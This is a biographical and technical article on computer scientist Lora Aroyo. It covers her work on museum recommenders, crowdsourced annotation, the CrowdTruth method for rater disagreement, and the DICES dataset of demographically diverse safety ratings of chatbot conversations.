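# Lora Aroyo: from semantic web research in Amsterdam to safety evaluation at Google DeepMind

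## Education, the Amsterdam professorship and the museum projects

Lora Aroyo is a computer scientist who leads a team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, working on data quality and the safety evaluation of generative AI. Before that she was a professor at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, where she worked with museum collections and television archives. One practical problem recurs throughout her career. Computer systems learn from labels that people supply, and developers test them against such labels, but people often disagree about which label is right.

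Aroyo holds an MSc from Sofia University and a PhD from the University of Twente, according to Google Research's profile *Lora Aroyo*. *Awarded Ph.D. Projects*, a list kept by her internal adviser at Twente, includes her thesis, *Intelligent Agents for Orientation on the WWW*, under 2001. Her doctoral work, which was as much about education as computing, produced a web-based learning system called AIMS. According to a course page at Eindhoven University of Technology, a student working on a course task could browse a map of the subject's concepts or run a keyword search, to which AIMS added terms from the task. *AIMS*, which Aroyo wrote with Dicheva while in Twente's Faculty of Educational Science and Technology, describes a system built on the same concept map and meant for instructors as well as learners.

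At Eindhoven she worked with the computer scientist Paul De Bra on teaching systems that adapt to the learner. Such a system needs a user model, a record of what a person knows, likes or needs, to decide what to show. Chepegin, Aroyo, De Bra and colleagues extended this approach from teaching to helping anyone find the right information on the growing web.

By April 2007 she was an assistant professor at VU Amsterdam while still managing a museum project at Eindhoven, according to Archives & Museum Informatics' speaker page *Lora Aroyo*. Europeana's *Lora Aroyo* lists her later position as associate professor in VU's Web & Media Group. She was head of that group when the university board made her full professor of human-computer interaction, as Amsterdam Data Science announced in *ADS Researcher Lora Aroyo Appointed Full Professor*. She later headed the department's User-Centric Data Science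 group. According to a biography at the University of Amsterdam, that group grew out of ideas she had worked on since 2010, the year her team opened INTERTAIN, a VU laboratory where computer scientists could run experiments with users. The same biography, from her time at Google Research, lists her as president of User Modeling Inc., the society that steers UMAP, the main conference series on user modeling.

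### CHIP, a recommender for the Rijksmuseum

The museum project was CHIP (Cultural Heritage Information Personalization), which the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam had run since 2005 with researchers from Eindhoven and the Telematica Institute. In *Personalized Museum Experience*, Aroyo, Brussee and colleagues (2007) explained that a museum would want a recommender because one-time visitors want the highlights, while regulars want to build on what they have already seen. Most visitors come only once, so a museum knows nothing about them when they arrive and cannot compare them with thousands of similar people, as an online shop does with its customers. CHIP therefore used descriptions of each object to guess what else a person might like.

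The CHIP team first had to repair those descriptions. The museum's public database held 729 popular works with staff annotations (labels or ratings that people attach to items), but the staff had used no standard vocabulary, and few of the terms were linked to one another. The team connected them to four reference vocabularies that other projects had already converted for the web: the Getty lists of artists, places and art terms, and Iconclass, a thesaurus of what pictures depict. Such linking is the central idea of the semantic web, in which publishers describe data with shared, machine-readable terms so that software can link facts from different collections. Once "Rembrandt" in the Rijksmuseum's data pointed to the Getty entry for Rembrandt, CHIP could also use Getty's information about him. However, *Recommendations based on semantically enriched museum collections* (Wang, Stash and colleagues,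 2008) reports links for just 263 of 485 artist names and 69 of 507 places of creation.

In their example of a recommendation, a visitor gives *The Night Watch* five stars, and CHIP stores the rating in the visitor's user model. It then follows the painting's links. The "creator" link leads to Rembrandt as a topic, and from him to *The Sampling Officials*, which he also painted. A "student of" link leads from Rembrandt to his teacher, Pieter Lastman. The visitor now sees one new painting and two topics, and can rate any of them, which updates the model and produces new recommendations.

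To rank what it finds, CHIP calculates a "belief value" for each topic. It first estimates how likely the visitor is to give the topic $j$ stars:

$$p_j = \frac{N_j + \lambda}{N_{\text{presented}} + 5\lambda}$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of works with that topic to which the visitor gave $j$ stars, $N_{\text{presented}}$ is the number of rated works with the topic, and $\lambda$, usually 1, is a smoothing term that stops a couple of ratings from counting as certainty. The topic's belief value is the sum of each $p_j$ times the value of $j$ stars, and an artwork's belief value is the average over its topics. In the 2007 version, one star was worth −1, three stars 0 and five stars 1. With those values, a single five-star Rembrandt was enough for CHIP to make a suggestion, but it gave the topic "Rembrandt" a belief of only 1/6. Five such ratings, with no lower ones, raised the belief to 1/2,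 the value of four stars.

Each recommendation had a "why" link. For a painting, it listed the features the work shared with others the visitor had liked. For a topic, it listed the liked works in which the topic occurred. Visitors could also inspect and correct their own profiles. Wang and colleagues conceded that CHIP gave all features of a work equal weight, so liking *The Night Watch* counted as much towards its material as towards Rembrandt, even though most works in the collection were made of the same material.

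In a first study, 39 museum visitors used the recommender for about 20 minutes each and filled in questionnaires before and after. Novices could name their own art interests significantly more precisely afterwards, and experts improved slightly. Because the study compared people with themselves, some of the gain may have come from looking at art for 20 minutes. A second study, run online with 63 people, is more informative about the design. The team randomly split participants into six groups and gave them five minutes to build a profile. The groups differed in the order in which works appeared and in whether people rated only works or also topics. The team then measured how closely the results matched participants' preferences.

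| Order of works | Rated works only | Rated works and topics |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 24% | 30% |
| Sorted by museum experts | 45% | 48% |
| Sorted by experts, plus own search | 49% | 44% |

Each group had roughly ten people, so the small differences between groups mean little. The one large difference is between the random order and the others. Choosing the first 20 paintings to cover a balanced spread of topics improved a newcomer's profile more than anything else the team varied.

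Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), with Aroyo among the co-authors, tested the "why" link in *The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance of a content-based...*. They asked people to pick six works for a short talk about their taste in art. Of the 60 people in the analysis, 22 used a plain version of CHIP, 19 had the "why" link and 19 saw a percentage showing how sure the system was. People with the "why" link picked a median of two recommended works, against one for those with the plain version. However, they did not trust the system significantly more and were no more willing to let it choose for them (10 of 19 would have done so, against 11 of 22 with the plain version). Showing the percentage had no measurable effect.

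Even the positive result deserves some caution, because the researchers excluded anyone in the "why" group who had never used the link. This left only people curious enough to click, and the researchers did not filter the plain group in the same way.

In interviews, participants often said they liked a picture for its mood, its looks or a personal association, but CHIP could only reason with concepts that experts had defined. One participant, an art expert, found the museum's labels too simple. Better recommendations would also need descriptions from people other than the museum's staff.

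### The public as annotators

Museums and archives were already asking for them, partly out of necessity. Dijkshoorn, Oosterman and colleagues (2012), in *Personalization in Crowd-driven Annotation for Cultural Heritage Collections*, a paper Aroyo co-wrote, pointed to institutions that had to put their collections online on limited funds. With Johan Oomen of the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision, the national broadcasting archive, Aroyo surveyed what such institutions were doing. Oomen and Aroyo, in *Crowdsourcing in the Cultural Heritage Domain* (2011), sorted the projects by what the public produced:

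- corrections and transcriptions of scanned material
- context, such as stories about an object
- new objects to fill gaps in a collection
- classification, mostly by tagging
- selections for an exhibition
- money

By October 2009, more than 6,000 volunteers had corrected over 7 million lines of old newspaper text for the National Library of Australia. The public often described objects differently from museum staff. In steve.museum, a tagging project run by American and British museums, 86% of the tags were absent from the museums' own documentation. But Oomen and Aroyo identified two critical challenges, quality and finding enough knowledgeable and loyal contributors. They also listed conflicting information and how to tell when an annotation is "good" or "finished" among the unsolved problems.

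In 2009 VU Amsterdam, the broadcaster KRO and the archive Sound and Vision launched *Waisda?*, an online game in which players watch television clips and type words for what they see and hear. A player scores when somebody else enters the same word within ten seconds. The tags give the archive labels for precise moments in the video. Matches also help check the labels, on the assumption that two people who independently type "horse" have probably seen a horse. In seven months players entered 340,000 tags, of which 40.3% matched.

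*An Evaluation of Labelling-Game Data for Video Retrieval* (Gligorov, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2013), another paper Aroyo co-authored, tested whether agreement between players is a good way to filter tags. The study used 197 clips from *Man Bijt Hond*, a humorous Dutch programme about everyday life, and 50 queries from the search logs of the programme's website. It compared search engines that differed only in the text they indexed. When the engine searched only matched tags, those that more than one player had entered, an average of 59% of the results were relevant, against 49% with all tags. But it found only 28% of the relevant clips, against 42% with all tags. The full set scored higher on the study's overall measure, which rewards both precision and completeness. The agreement filter was meant to protect quality, but it also removed useful tags that only one player had entered. For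 36 of the 50 queries, these tags turned up relevant clips that the matched tags had missed, about four per query.

To score the search engines, the team needed ground truth, the labels treated as correct. These came from volunteer raters, who watched clips and marked which queries each one fitted. Raters disagreed 10.1% of the time, about as often as a rater called a clip relevant (9.5%). Gligorov and colleagues went by majority vote and counted a tie as "relevant", reasoning that the rater who said no had probably overlooked something. Since 134 of the 197 clips had just two raters, one person's yes was enough for most of the collection. The reasoning is sensible for concrete things that are either in the picture or not, but it would be much harder to defend for a query about whether a clip is funny.

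Another limit of game tags was that players mostly described objects in general terms, as Gligorov, Hildebrand and colleagues (2011) found in an earlier analysis of *Waisda?*, *On the Role of User-generated Metadata in Audio Visual Collections*. Such tags help a viewer looking for a clip with a bird in it, but they are not much use to a curator who needs the species. Oosterman (2014) observed in *Crowdsourcing Knowledge-Intensive Tasks In Cultural Heritage* that a collection's own curators do not always have the expertise needed to annotate art, so they cannot always add the missing detail themselves.

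Aroyo and her VU colleagues introduced nichesourcing in a 2012 paper. In nichesourcing, an institution gives tasks that need expertise to small groups who already know the subject, such as keen amateurs, instead of to the public at large. Her group applied the idea in Accurator, a project whose subjects included fashion.

In *Time-based tags for fiction movies*, a small study without Aroyo, Melgar Estrada, Hildebrand and colleagues had film experts and novices play *Waisda?* with five film clips. Both groups entered similar numbers of mostly factual tags, and the experts' specialist vocabulary appeared only among the rarer ones. They concluded that competitive games are a poor way to draw out expert descriptions. The scoring rule probably explains much of this, since players earn nothing for a technical term that no opponent is likely to type.

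These projects did not settle whose label counts when annotators disagree. *Waisda?* accepted labels that two players shared, and nichesourcing relied on the people who knew the most. Relying on experts works when expertise can settle the question, such as the species of a bird, but not when two careful people reasonably see different things in the same item. Neither approach could distinguish that kind of disagreement from an ordinary mistake. Aroyo later developed the CrowdTruth method with Chris Welty of IBM to try to do so.

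## IBM Watson, Chris Welty and the CrowdTruth method

Watson, an IBM system for answering questions in ordinary language, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. For each question, it searched sources such as encyclopaedias for possible answers, scored each answer by the evidence for it and gave the highest-scoring one. By 2012, IBM was working with American hospitals to adapt Watson to help doctors with diagnosis (Computing Community Consortium, 2012). Work on cancer care had advanced furthest.

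A medical version of Watson had to extract facts from medical writing, such as that a drug treats a disease or causes a side effect. This task is called relation extraction. The software needed sentences that people had already labelled, and these were slow to produce. *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard* (Aroyo and Welty, 2013) describes an earlier attempt with experts. The experts needed eight months and ten pages of instructions to reach an inter-rater reliability above 0.60 for only five relations (1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level).

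Chris Welty, a computer scientist with a PhD from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, was one of Watson's technical leaders. Like Aroyo, he had a background in the semantic web. In 2013 he and two others accepted the Feigenbaum Prize, an award for experimental AI research, on behalf of the Watson team, according to IBM Research's *AAAI recognizes Watson for what it can, and will do* (2013).

Aroyo worked on the labelling problem as a visiting researcher at IBM, where she and the Watson team developed CrowdTruth, according to Google Research. Her sabbatical there was probably in 2013, two years after the *Jeopardy!* match, but the collaboration had started earlier. In *Harnessing Disagreement for Event Semantics* (2012), she and Welty proposed using disagreement among raters. She gave a talk in October 2012 on crowdsourcing ground truth for medical text, according to a list of talks at VU University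 Amsterdam. IBM gave her a Faculty Award for this work that year, the first of four.

In their early experiments, Aroyo and Welty took sentences from Wikipedia's medical articles and highlighted two terms in each. They asked crowd workers which of 12 relations the sentence expressed between the terms. Workers could choose several relations, or "none" or "other". One sentence described methylergometrine as a drug that doctors use to prevent or control excessive bleeding. Eight workers chose "treats" and five chose "prevents". Expert judges found both readings reasonable, but a dataset that allowed one right answer per sentence would have recorded only one of them.

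### The seven myths

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, built a general argument on such cases. They listed seven beliefs about annotation that they considered myths:

- One truth: each item has a single correct label.
- Disagreement is bad: it is a sign of poor work or a poorly defined task.
- Detailed guidelines help: more rules produce better labels.
- One is enough: a single rater per item will do.
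- Experts are better: people who know the subject give better labels.
- All examples are created equal: a clear item and a vague one should count the same.
- Once done, forever valid: labels do not need updating.

Their example against the first belief was a sentence linking gadolinium agents to a disease in patients with kidney failure. Some raters labeled the relation "causes" and others "side effect". The medical vocabulary used for the task defines these as different relations, but neither experts nor lay people could tell which one the sentence expressed.

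Two sentences about typhus illustrate why disagreement can be useful. The first describes antibiotics as the first-line treatment for the disease, and every worker chose "treats". The second describes how people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War. It implies that antibiotics treat typhus but does not state it, and workers disagreed on the answer. Their disagreement indicates that the sentence is a poor example for teaching a machine how text expresses "treats".

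Annotation guidelines can make raters agree without making their labels correct. Aroyo and Welty pointed to the rules for ACE 2002, an earlier relation-extraction dataset, which required raters to treat geographic relations as fixed. Raters therefore had to label Monica Lewinsky as being in Washington in a sentence about her coming "here" to escape the chaos of the capital.

Usually, more than 90% of the examples were labeled by only one person each. When Aroyo and Welty compared groups of 10, 20 and 30 workers per sentence, the overall spread of answers was the same with 20 as with 30, but different with 10. Further tests put the minimum number of workers at 15.

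The evidence on experts is weaker than the myth's name suggests. In an early trial, two experts agreed on 30% of sentences, and the crowd's most popular answer matched 95% of those agreed labels (the 2013 report gives 85%). In a later trial, judges rated the crowd's labels as 81% accurate on average over the 12 relations, against 79% for experts. But the crowd was ahead only because of one vague relation, "associated with", on which the experts scored 31%. Without it, the experts averaged 84% and the crowd 80%. The experts' top choice was also reasonable every time, compared with 74% of the time for the crowd's.

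A better argument for lay raters is that they read more literally. One sentence mentioned a doctor who first identified "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease. Experts marked the relationship as "causes" because they knew that one caused the other, although the sentence did not state this. Software that learns how sentences express a relation needs the literal reading.

Aroyo and Welty had less to say about whether labels stay valid over time, which they wrote they had only begun to study. As an example, they thought raters would have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001.

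The article's broadest claim was that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closest to consensus. None of these examples requires so strong a claim. Whether antibiotics cure typhus does not depend on what raters think, even if a particular sentence is open to interpretation. The narrower point about labels has lasted better. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), reviewing research from 2020 to 2025, still criticised the habit of treating human disagreement as technical noise.

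### From votes to scores

CrowdTruth distinguishes three sources of disagreement: careless raters, unclear items and overlapping labels. Aroyo and Welty took this division from a 1923 theory of meaning by Ogden and Richards, which connects a sign, its interpreter and the thing the sign refers to. The sources are easier to tell apart when many raters label each item and each rater labels many items. A careless rater disagrees with others on most items, while an unclear item divides raters who otherwise agree.

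The scoring starts by turning each rater's choices into a vector, a list with a 1 for every relation the rater chose and a 0 for the rest. Adding up the lists gives a vector $V_s$ of votes for sentence $s$. In the early version, the score for a relation $r$ was the cosine of the angle between that vector and the relation's own axis, the vector that would result if people had chosen only $r$:

$$\text{score}(s,r)=\frac{V_s(r)}{\sqrt{\sum_k V_s(k)^2}}$$

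Suppose three relations receive 8, 2 and 1 votes. The length of the vector is $\sqrt{64+4+1}\approx 8.31$, so the first relation scores $8/8.31=0.96$ and the second $2/8.31=0.24$. If the votes are 5, 5 and 1, the length is $\sqrt{51}\approx 7.14$, and the first two relations score 0.70 each. The highest score measures the sentence's clarity, which is 0.96 in the first case and 0.70 in the second. Clear sentences then count for more when researchers train or test a system.

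Aroyo and Welty treated the score as the probability that a sentence expresses the relation, but the score can rise even when the relation's share of the votes falls. A relation with five votes scores 0.70 if one other relation also has five, but 0.90 if six others have one vote each, although five is then less than half of the total.

The early version also had a circular problem. Unclear sentences make good raters look unreliable, and unreliable raters make clear sentences look ambiguous. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, a paper with Aroyo and Welty among its authors, dealt with this by calculating the quality of raters, items and labels from one another. The quality of an item $u$ is the average agreement between pairs of its raters, weighted by how good those raters are:

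$$U(u)=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j} c_{ij}(u)\,W(i)\,W(j)}{\sum_{i\neq j} W(i)\,W(j)}$$

Here $W(i)$ is the quality of rater $i$, and $c_{ij}(u)$ is the cosine between two raters' choices, with unreliable labels given less weight. A rater's quality is their average agreement with each of the other raters multiplied by their average agreement with everyone else's combined votes. Both averages give clear items more weight. A label's quality is the chance that when one rater picks it, another rater of the same item picks it too.

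Each quantity depends on the other two, so the calculation starts with every quality set to 1 and recalculates all three repeatedly until the values hardly change. The final score for a label is the share of raters who chose it, with each rater weighted by $W(i)$. If 11 equally good raters each chose one relation, votes of 8, 2 and 1 would now give 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09.

### Crowd workers against medical students

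The main test of the medical work used the early cosine score. In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2016) collected 3,984 sentences from abstracts of medical papers and had 15 crowd workers label each one. They also had expert labels for 975 of the sentences, from a third-year medical student who had just taken the US licensing exam. They focused on two relations, "cause" and "treat".

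The team accepted as correct any label on which the crowd and the student agreed, and settled the others themselves. They measured quality with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of positive labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that are labeled positive). The crowd's labels scored 0.907 for "cause" and 0.966 for "treat", compared with 0.844 and 0.912 for the students' labels. The difference was statistically significant only for "treat".

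The team then trained the same software on labels from different sources and compared its F1 scores on the 975 sentences. The automatic labels came from a common shortcut, which treats a sentence as expressing a relation whenever it contains two terms that a medical database links by that relation.

| Source of the training labels | "Cause" | "Treat" |
|---|---|---|
| 15 crowd workers, CrowdTruth score | 0.642 | 0.854 |
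| One medical student | 0.638 | 0.832 |
| Automatic labels | 0.575 | 0.856 |
| One crowd worker, picked at random | 0.483 | 0.811 |

The crowd and the students performed about equally well. For "cause", software trained on crowd labels found more of the true cases than software trained on the students' labels (recall of 0.743 against 0.604) but also raised more false alarms (precision of 0.565 against 0.672). With all 3,984 sentences, crowd labels scored higher than automatic ones, at 0.640 against 0.619 for "cause" and 0.880 against 0.736 for "treat".

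The study compared 15 lay people with one student, so it cannot settle whether lay people label as well as experts. Dumitrache and colleagues acknowledged that several experts per sentence would have been better. They argued that the crowd was cheaper, since 15 crowd workers together cost $0.66 per sentence and one student about $2.00. They put the crowd's cost at two-thirds of the experts', but by these prices it was one-third. The team also dropped 47 sentence labels on which they could not agree, which probably put CrowdTruth at a disadvantage, since the method is meant for such cases.

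The experiment did not include a majority vote of the same crowd, so it left open whether the gain came from measuring disagreement or from asking more people.

### Comparison with majority vote

Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, again including Aroyo and Welty, made that comparison on four tasks in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018). In two tasks, workers chose from a fixed list of medical relations or of news events that a tweet might be about. In the other two, they answered freely, highlighting words for events in a news sentence or typing tags for a sound. The table gives F1 scores.

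| Task | Items | Workers per item | CrowdTruth | Majority vote | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations | 975 | 15 | 0.908 | 0.847 | 0.895 |
| Events in tweets | 3,019 | 7 | 0.955 | 0.932 | none |
| Events in news | 200 | 15 | 0.956 | 0.544 | 0.963 |
| Sounds | 284 | 10 | 0.843 | 0.45 or less | 0.45 or less |

CrowdTruth beat majority vote on every task, but the large gaps are partly due to how the tests were set up. Majority vote accepts a label if at least half of the workers chose it, and otherwise takes the most popular one. This works poorly when workers type their own labels, because one might reasonably describe a sound as "balloon popping" and another as "gunshot". In the sound task, the reference set accepted every tag left after the team removed spammers. No method could lose marks for a wrong tag, so the test favoured whichever method kept the most tags.

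The gaps were much smaller on the two tasks with fixed lists of answers, and some of CrowdTruth's advantage may come from tuning. Majority vote used a fixed cut-off of one half, while the researchers tried many cut-offs for CrowdTruth and reported the best one for each task. One author alone also decided each disputed label in the reference set. As a check, the team repeated the comparison using only the experts' labels as the standard. CrowdTruth still did better on the two free-answer tasks that had experts, but majority vote did essentially as well on medical relations.

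In 2013, Aroyo and Welty acknowledged that their approach could seem "self-promoting", because accepting more answers as correct makes it easier to score well.

This worry applies less to the finding about the number of raters. Scores levelled off at about 5 workers per tweet, 8 per medical sentence and 10 per news sentence, but for sounds they were still rising at 10. No single number suits every task, and in a 2026 study Welty returned to the question of how many raters are needed.

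### Raters with a consistent minority view

CrowdTruth preserves disagreement about items, but it still scores raters by how much they agree with others. It can therefore give a low score to a careful, consistent rater who sees things differently from most people.

In an invented example, ten raters label equal numbers of easy and contested items. They all agree on the easy items, but on every contested item the same eight choose label A and the same two choose label B. The first round of the CrowdTruth 2.0 calculation gives each of the eight a quality score of 0.87 and each of the two a score of 0.31. When raters are weighted by these scores, label B gets 0.08 on a contested item, although a fifth of the raters chose it.

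In their 2015 article, Aroyo and Welty gave a partial answer by labelling a worker low quality only if the worker consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker. They also left the least clear sentences out of the calculation so that workers would not be penalised for being given unclear material. In the four-task study, Dumitrache and colleagues wrote that they wanted only to find workers "in constant disagreement", not to penalise disagreement with the majority, and they checked a sample of the decisions by hand. The *CrowdTruth 2.0* paper adds that agreement between individual raters can help identify "communities of thought".

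The 2015 rule would keep the two raters in the example, since they always agree with each other, but it would not restore their influence. CrowdTruth 2.0 averages a rater's agreement over all the others, so the pair's differences with the other eight outweigh their perfect agreement with each other. A researcher could look for such pairs, but the published formulas include no step for finding them or protecting their votes.

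How much this matters depends on the task. A worker who is nearly alone in seeing a medical relation in a sentence has probably misread it. But when workers judge whether a joke is offensive, two who disagree with the other eight may know something from experience that the eight do not, and the formulas contain no information about who the raters are.

### Work with Welty after IBM

Welty left IBM for Google Research in New York in the summer of 2014, and most of the joint papers on CrowdTruth date from after his move. In one of them, *Crowdsourcing Semantic Label Propagation in Relation Classification* (2018), Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty addressed the cost of collecting 15 labels for every sentence by using 2,050 crowd-labelled sentences to correct 235,000 automatically labelled ones.

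For each automatically labelled sentence, they found the most similar crowd-labelled sentence by comparing the words between the two terms. They then averaged the automatic label with the crowd's score, giving the crowd's score more weight the more similar the sentences were. Suppose the automatic label for a relation is 1, the nearest crowd-labelled sentence has a similarity of 0.9, and the crowd gave that sentence a score of 0.1. The label then drops to $(1+0.9\times0.1)/(1+0.9)=0.57$.

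Software trained on the corrected labels scored 0.512 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all possible cut-offs, compared with 0.294 using the automatic labels alone and 0.372 when the crowd-labelled sentences were simply added to the training data. Correcting the labels was a more practical use of graded labels than the earlier medical experiment, in which the software still needed a yes or no for every sentence.

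Aroyo had other ties to New York. She was a visiting scholar at Columbia University's Data Science Institute, according to the University of Amsterdam biography. She was also chief scientist at Tagasauris, a start-up that combined machine learning with human labelling to describe videos, images and text, mainly to make video easier to search. Her job was to guide the human labelling, which was similar to the tagging she had studied in Dutch television archives. She later joined Google Research in New York, where Welty was already working.

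## Google Research: data quality and the safety of chatbots

Aroyo's published biographies give no date for her move from VU Amsterdam to Google Research in New York. *Data Excellence for AI* (Aroyo, Lease and colleagues, 2021) lists her there in November 2021. She had probably arrived by February of that year, when she and Praveen Paritosh wrote a post for the company's AI blog.

Aroyo described the work of her team, Data Excellence for Evaluating Responsibly (DEER), in a biography for the Open Data Institute webinar *The many faces of responsible AI*. The team was part of Google's Responsible AI organisation and developed ways to measure the quality of data that people label or machines generate. It focused on adversarial data, which are inputs that developers use to try to provoke unsafe output when testing generative AI.

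### Data excellence

In 2020, Aroyo gave a talk called *Data Excellence* at a workshop on crowdsourcing. At another workshop that year, she and her co-organisers proposed that data is excellent when it represents a phenomenon accurately, has explanatory power, can be maintained over time and reused for other purposes, and is collected and stored responsibly.

The model for this was software engineering. After decades of costly failures, software engineers adopted routine checks such as code reviews, but nothing comparable existed for data. Aroyo and colleagues named four properties that such checks should cover:

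- Maintainability: people can keep a large dataset in order as it grows and changes.
- Validity: the data helps explain what it is supposed to measure. Researchers can test this against an outside measure, as education researchers compare grades with what students later achieve.
- Reliability: collecting the data again gives the same result.
- Fidelity: the dataset represents reality well. Poor sampling can damage it, for example when data from one user ends up in both the training set and the test set.

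They acknowledged that data quality had no standard metrics. A model's test score is a poor substitute because it measures how well the model fits the dataset, even if the dataset represents the world poorly. If a test set's builders drop every item on which raters disagreed, a model can score highly and still fail on such cases when people use it.

Reliability is the easiest of the four to measure, since a team can repeat the work. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) did this with 990 chatbot conversations. They recruited 96 raters in the United States and India and had 40 of them answer 24 safety questions about each conversation. Four months later they repeated the task with another group of 96, which included 19 people from the first round. Eleven of the 19 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and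 one did so 3,199 times. Differences in background cannot explain these contradictions, because each is between two answers from the same person. The paper does not say how many answers each person repeated, so readers cannot turn these counts into error rates.

Raters also disagreed with one another. In about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 votes. The usual practice of asking three to five people can easily miss such a split. If raters are evenly divided on a conversation, three chosen at random will still all agree a quarter of the time.

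### The DICES dataset

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) released the 990 conversations and a second set of 350 as DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). Both sets came from a collection of about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot from Google's LaMDA project into unsafe replies. No conversation was longer than five turns.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
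|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123 (104 after removals) |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Safety label from experts | no | yes |

The smaller set is better suited to comparing groups, because every rater judged every conversation. The team aimed for 120 raters, with equal numbers in 12 groups that combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine and white). It removed people who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. That left 104 raters, 57 women and 47 men.

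Each rater read a conversation and answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply. Eight were about harmful content, four about unfair bias, one about misinformation, one about political affiliation and two about breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Raters could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a single "yes" made the reply unsafe overall. By this rule, just over 60% of the 36,400 ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

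The rule makes sense because one serious fault is enough to make a reply unsafe, but it also lets small mistakes add up. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions at random, that rater will mark 28% of harmless replies as unsafe with 16 questions, and 38% with the 24 questions of the larger set. The overall ratings of the two sets are therefore not directly comparable. A group of raters could also look more sensitive to harm only because its members made more mistakes.

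In one conversation, a user wrote about going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which Aroyo co-authored, reports that 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because 70% of Black raters called the reply unsafe, against 36% of white raters. A majority vote on it would therefore depend on whom the researchers had recruited.

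### Differences between groups of raters

Homan and colleagues wanted to know whether such differences held across the whole dataset. They analysed 101,286 overall ratings, which 252 raters had given to all 1,340 conversations. Simple averages could mislead, because some people are stricter than others and some conversations are worse than others. The team therefore used a multilevel model, which estimates these influences separately. In simplified form, it describes the rating that rater $i$ gives to conversation $j$ as

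$$y_{ij}=\alpha+a_i+c_j+\beta_1x_{i1}+\dots+\beta_kx_{ik}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a starting point shared by all ratings, $a_i$ is how strict the rater is in general, and $c_j$ is how unsafe the conversation seems to raters in general. Each $\beta$ is the effect of a characteristic $x$, such as an age group, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. A second version of the model added combinations of characteristics, such as race with gender.

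Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. In the model's estimates, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than white raters of either gender. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. According to one passage, "safe" ratings fell by 35% with each step up in age group, but according to the discussion, younger raters flagged more conversations as unsafe.

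The severity of a conversation affected some groups' ratings more than others'. Experts had graded 656 of the conversations from benign to extreme. Between those two grades, an Indigenous rater's chance of answering "unsafe" rose from 20% to 53%, while a white rater's rose by 11 percentage points. However, only ten raters identified as Indigenous. Homan and colleagues also estimated that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were 3.12 times as likely as white raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data is compatible with no difference.

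Group membership also left much of the variation in ratings unexplained, so two people from the same group may still judge a conversation very differently. The raters' recorded characteristics and the round of data collection explained 28% of the variation, and adding the combinations raised this to only 30%. The full model, which also accounted for differences between individual raters and between conversations, explained 60%.

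Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, another paper with Aroyo, asked whether the members of a group share a view that sets them apart. Their group association index divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else:

$$\text{GAI}=\frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement with everyone else}}$$

If the members of a group agree with one another at 0.30 and with outsiders at 0.25, the index is $0.30/0.25=1.2$. Any value above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. High agreement within the group would not be enough to show this, because everybody agrees on an easy task. A value below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders, so the group probably contains several different views.

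For its main results, the team measured agreement within a group by inter-rater reliability, and agreement between raters from different groups by a corresponding measure. To test whether a result could be due to chance, they shuffled the raters' demographic details many times and counted how often a random group produced a value as extreme. On the 350 DICES conversations, neither age nor gender alone gave a significant result. Latine raters as a whole scored 1.139, and five combinations of race and gender also stood out.

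| Group | Raters | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

White men agreed with one another largely because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters. Their index was the only one in the table that remained significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons, and it was based on nine people. Some combinations of age and race were too small to test, such as white millennials, of whom the pool included only two.

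The index also doesn't show how much agreement there is. Values of 0.03 and 0.025 give 1.2, just as 0.30 and 0.25 do, although the first group barely agrees. The team applied the same method to D3, a set of 4,554 social media comments that 4,309 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. The highest index there was 2.225, for raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries. They agreed with each other less than the white men in DICES did, at only 0.137, but they agreed with everyone else even less, at 0.061. Age and region mattered more in D3, so the characteristics that divide raters on one task may not divide them on another.

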